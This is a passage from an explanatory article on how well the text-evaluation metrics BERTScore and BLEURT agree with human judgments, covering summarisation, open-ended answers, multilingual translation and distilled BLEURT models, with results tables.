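WebNLG is also a fairly easy test of domain shift. Its facts come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and BLEURT's synthetic training pairs are altered Wikipedia sentences. WebNLG's subject matter is therefore closer to BLEURT's training data than that of, say, hospital discharge letters.

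### Summaries of news articles

Both metrics did poorly on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Annotators had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024), in *METAMETRICS*, compared dozens of metrics with these ratings, using 30% of the data to tune combinations of metrics and the rest for testing. The figures are Kendall's tau:

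| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.181 | 0.127 |
| BLEU | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| BLEURT | 0.185 | 0.070 | 0.114 | 0.189 | 0.140 |
| Tuned combination of the older metrics | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.276 | 0.210 |
| G-Eval (prompted GPT-4) | 0.429 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.422 |

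An average tau of 0.127 means that BERTScore ranks about 56 of 100 pairs of summaries in the same order as the annotators, compared with about 71 for G-Eval. The tuned combination of older metrics reaches only half of G-Eval's tau, so the other older metrics also lack most of the information missing from BERTScore and BLEURT.

Much of the difference is probably because G-Eval reads the source article, and BERTScore and BLEURT don't. This matters for consistency, which means that the summary doesn't contradict its source. An excellent summary can also choose different points from the reference. As with captions, the three versions of BERTScore (precision, recall and F1) give different results. Winata and colleagues cite earlier work in which recall did well on consistency but not on coherence, while F1 did well on relevance but not on consistency.

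BLEURT's small lead over BLEU may not be real. Winata and colleagues also report Spearman correlations, which are normally higher than tau, and are higher for every other metric in their table on each quality. BLEURT's Spearman correlation for fluency is 0.062, about half its tau of 0.114, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. BLEURT's average Spearman correlation (0.152) is lower than those of BERTScore (0.172) and BLEU (0.175).

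### Summaries of annual reports

BLEURT did worse in a study of London Stock Exchange companies' annual reports, which average about 80 pages. In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026) scored thirteen summarisation methods on 500 such reports. BLEURT gave all of them negative scores, between −0.84 and −1.07, and the researchers conclude that it is unsuitable for evaluating these systems.

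The negative scores are not a fault in themselves, because BLEURT has no fixed range. They probably come from a version older than BLEURT-20. The published averages suggest that BLEURT is about as suitable as BERTScore for ranking the 13 methods, since the two metrics put 74 of the 78 pairs of methods in the same order.

Zmandar and colleagues also damaged the summaries of their best system and counted how often each metric scored the intact version higher:

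| Metric | Words dropped | Neighbouring words swapped | Words replaced by mask-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| BERTScore | 61% | 63% | 67% |
| BLEURT | 56% | 63% | 57% |

Random guessing would give 50%. BLEURT's result is surprising, because its training on synthetic data includes sentences with dropped and mask-filled words, and it did much better on missing words in Chen and Eger's harder test. Text length is a likely cause, since damage beyond BLEURT's 512-token limit can't affect the score.

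ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, has an advantage on these data. The references are sections cut directly from the reports, such as the letter to shareholders, and the system's summaries are also largely extracts. An intact summary can therefore share long passages with a reference word for word, and any damage breaks up those passages. ROUGE-2 would have much less of an advantage on freshly written summaries. No one rated the summaries in this test, so the results show how sensitive the metrics are to damage, but not which metric agrees with readers.

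### Why a BERTScore of 85% doesn't mean 85% similar

Open-ended questions leave the most freedom, because many different answers are equally good. For *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) collected questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as *What is the least stressful job?* They had five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each one in under 50 words. After they removed questions that any model had declined to answer, 11,528 remained. The references were the replies that people had posted, with a median of 14 per question, and each answer received its highest BERTScore against any of them.

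To find the floor, Krishnappa and colleagues also paired each question's replies with an answer that the same model had given to a different question. These are the average BERTScore F1 values:

| | Raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the right question (range over five models) | 85.3% to 86.6% | 19.8% to 26.6% |
| Answers to a different question | 84.25% | 13.8% |

An answer to the wrong question gets a raw F1 of 84.25%. An average of 85.3% is therefore only about 7% of the way from that score to a perfect copy's, and 86.6% is about 15% of the way. A raw F1 of 85% is not evidence of strong agreement with people, because it reflects little more than that both texts are short pieces of English.

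Baseline rescaling helps, but misplaced answers still score above zero on RECOM. The rescaling baseline comes from single random pairs of web sentences, whereas RECOM keeps the best of many matches, and its texts are all informal writing of similar length. Both differences probably raise the scores of misplaced answers. Anyone can easily check for this effect by shuffling their own outputs and scoring them again.

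Raw scores also mislead when people compare them directly with human ratings. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which tests whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, found that BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human judgment among its metrics but exceeded the human rating in 82% of cases. The study treats this as dangerous leniency towards bad simplifications. Some of the excess may only reflect the scale, because scores clustered near the top will exceed most human ratings even when they rank the sentences correctly. In either case, a threshold such as "accept everything above 0.8" would be unsafe.

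### Is the answer on topic, or is it better?

RECOM tests separately whether a metric can distinguish real answers from misplaced ones and whether it can distinguish better models from worse ones. People often expect one metric to do both. Krishnappa and colleagues measure both abilities with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

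The best metric for the first job was the cosine similarity between two sentence vectors, each representing a whole text. It separated real answers from misplaced ones with a *d* of about 2, compared with about 0.8 for BERTScore precision. But it gave the five models almost identical scores, with a *d* below 0.1 for every pair. Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that this happens because training the encoders that produce these vectors pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart, so five answers on the same topic end up with nearly the same vector. They did not test this explanation directly.

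BERTScore precision seemed much better at the second job, with a *d* of up to 0.63 between models. The answers' lengths suggest why:

| Model | Average length in words | BERTScore precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 86.70% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 86.39% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 85.24% |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 84.83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 84.79% |

Ranking the models by precision gives the same order as ranking them from shortest to longest answers. Precision only measures whether each word of the answer has a match, so a three-word answer such as *Brushing my teeth* needs just one similar reply among dozens to score well. When Krishnappa and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of length, the largest difference between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F1. The largest difference in MoverScore was smaller to begin with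 and fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the correction doesn't erase every difference between models.

This doesn't prove that BERTScore would miss a real difference in quality, because the five models may be about equally good. Nobody rated the answers by hand, but three language models acting as judges gave misplaced answers about 1.2 out of 5 for relevance, against 4.1 to 4.6 for real ones. Their scores for how well the answers reflected the replies differed little between the five models. Their relevance scores differed somewhat and were higher for the models with longer answers, the reverse of BERTScore's order. A developer who chose by BERTScore precision would therefore have picked the tersest model instead of a wordier one that the judges rated more relevant.

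### BERTScore in other languages

BERTScore and BLEURT compare a candidate with a reference, so they need to handle only the language of those two texts. When a system translates Galen's ancient Greek into English, both metrics receive two English texts. Unfamiliar subjects can still make their scores less reliable. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* reports a Pearson correlation with the experts' scores of 0.75 for BERTScore and 0.32 for BLEURT on its 60 translations. The 95% interval for BERTScore, 0.61 to 0.84, lies above BLEURT's, which works out at about 0.07 to 0.53. COMET, another fine-tuned metric, did nearly as well as BERTScore in rank correlation, so the study is cautious about concluding that trained metrics do worse in general.

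To score text in another language, BERTScore needs only an encoder that covers that language. Zhang and colleagues suggest multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages, but warn that its results are less stable for languages with little training text. *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* (2025), a study of generating dictionary definitions in Belarusian, explains that BERTScore depends on the quality of the vectors it compares. BLEU uses no vectors, so the amount of text an encoder was trained on doesn't affect it.

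A weak encoder can still give high scores. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025), a study of small models that write children's stories in Indian languages, reports BERTScores between 0.944 and 0.982 for pairs of Bengali stories, while BLEU was low throughout. The study attributes this to BERTScore recognising similar meaning behind different words. That may be partly right, but an encoder that gave high similarities to almost any two Bengali texts would produce scores like these too. Long texts also raise the scores, because each token has more candidates for its best match. Telling the two explanations apart would require scores for deliberately mismatched stories.

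### BLEURT beyond English

BLEURT also needs a multilingual encoder, as well as ratings, which exist for only a few languages. For the 2020 WMT contest, Sellam, Pu and colleagues had to cover 14 language pairs with ratings and four without. They hoped that a model fine-tuned on the pooled ratings would also work for languages without any.

They tried two encoders. One was the public multilingual BERT, with 12 layers. The other was a model with 24 layers that they pretrained themselves on text in 19 languages from the WMT contests. To check the approach, they trained on 216,541 ratings from 2015 to 2018 and tested on 2019 data. The next table gives DARR for translations from English:

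| Into | Ratings in training? | BERTScore | BLEURT, public encoder | BLEURT, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | no | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.577 |
| Kazakh | no | 0.533 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Lithuanian | no | 0.463 | 0.516 | 0.584 |
| Czech | yes | 0.485 | 0.506 | 0.603 |
| German | yes | 0.345 | 0.364 | 0.422 |
| Russian | yes | 0.580 | 0.592 | 0.492 |
| Chinese | yes | 0.347 | 0.381 | 0.337 |
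| Average of all 11 pairs without English as target | | 0.435 | 0.459 | 0.502 |

With the larger encoder, BLEURT beats BERTScore in all three languages for which it had no training ratings, so what it learns from ratings in one language carries over to others. But much of the gain comes from the encoder. With the public encoder, which the BERTScore figures probably also use, BLEURT is slightly behind BERTScore for Gujarati and Kazakh and ahead only for Lithuanian.

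BLEURT did much worse on Russian and Chinese with the larger encoder than with the public one. Both versions learned from the same ratings, so the cause must be the encoder or its pretraining. Sellam, Pu and colleagues did not identify the cause, and for Chinese they entered a separate model built on a Chinese BERT.

In BERTScore's own figures, the metric agreed with raters better for Gujarati and Kazakh than for German or Chinese, despite the warning about languages with little text. This is probably because systems for Gujarati and Kazakh differed more in quality, so the figures don't show that BERTScore's vectors are better for Gujarati than for German.

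### BLEURT-20 and its smaller copies

For BLEURT-20, the version Google recommends, the developers switched to RemBERT, a multilingual encoder with 32 layers and 579 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 430,000 rated WMT pairs. Pu and colleagues tested models of this kind on Japanese, Polish and Tamil without training them on ratings for those languages. Each time they added ratings in another language to the training data, the models' agreement with human ratings improved on all three. A 6-layer model did better at first, but the 32-layer model gained more and finished ahead.

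Size matters because 104 languages share the capacity of one model. When Pu and colleagues pretrained their smaller encoders on 18 languages instead of 104, agreement with raters rose at every size, and most for the smallest. But a metric with 579 million parameters is awkward to run on the same hardware as a large translation system.

Their solution was *distillation*, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the scores of a large one (the teacher). Students can learn from any sentence pair that the teacher has scored, so they don't depend on scarce human ratings. Pu and colleagues used their 80 million altered Wikipedia pairs together with the WMT sentences. They also trained five students of each size, each for its own group of languages, so that no student had to cover all of them. The table gives average DARR for translations out of English in the 2020 data:

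| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned directly on ratings | Distilled | Share of the teacher's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32 layers | 579 million | 0.523 | | |
| Student, 12 layers | 167 million | 0.438 | 0.484 | 93% |
| Student, 6 layers | 45 million | 0.403 | 0.444 | 85% |
| Student, 3 layers | 30 million | 0.369 | 0.401 | 77% |

The teacher orders about 76 of 100 pairs correctly, the 12-layer student 74 and the 3-layer student 70. The losses are smaller for translations into English, where the 12-layer student scores 0.217 and the teacher 0.225. The parameter counts are for one student. A team that works in every language would need all five, and five 12-layer students together take up more space than the teacher.

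The 12-layer student scores about 86 translations per second on a modest graphics card and about five without one. With more efficient batching, that is two and a half to three times as fast as the teacher. Pu and colleagues measured only the students' agreement with raters, not whether they share the teacher's particular mistakes. The students probably do, since every label they learn from is one of the teacher's scores. A student of BLEURT-20 may well give the repeated hotel review a high score too.
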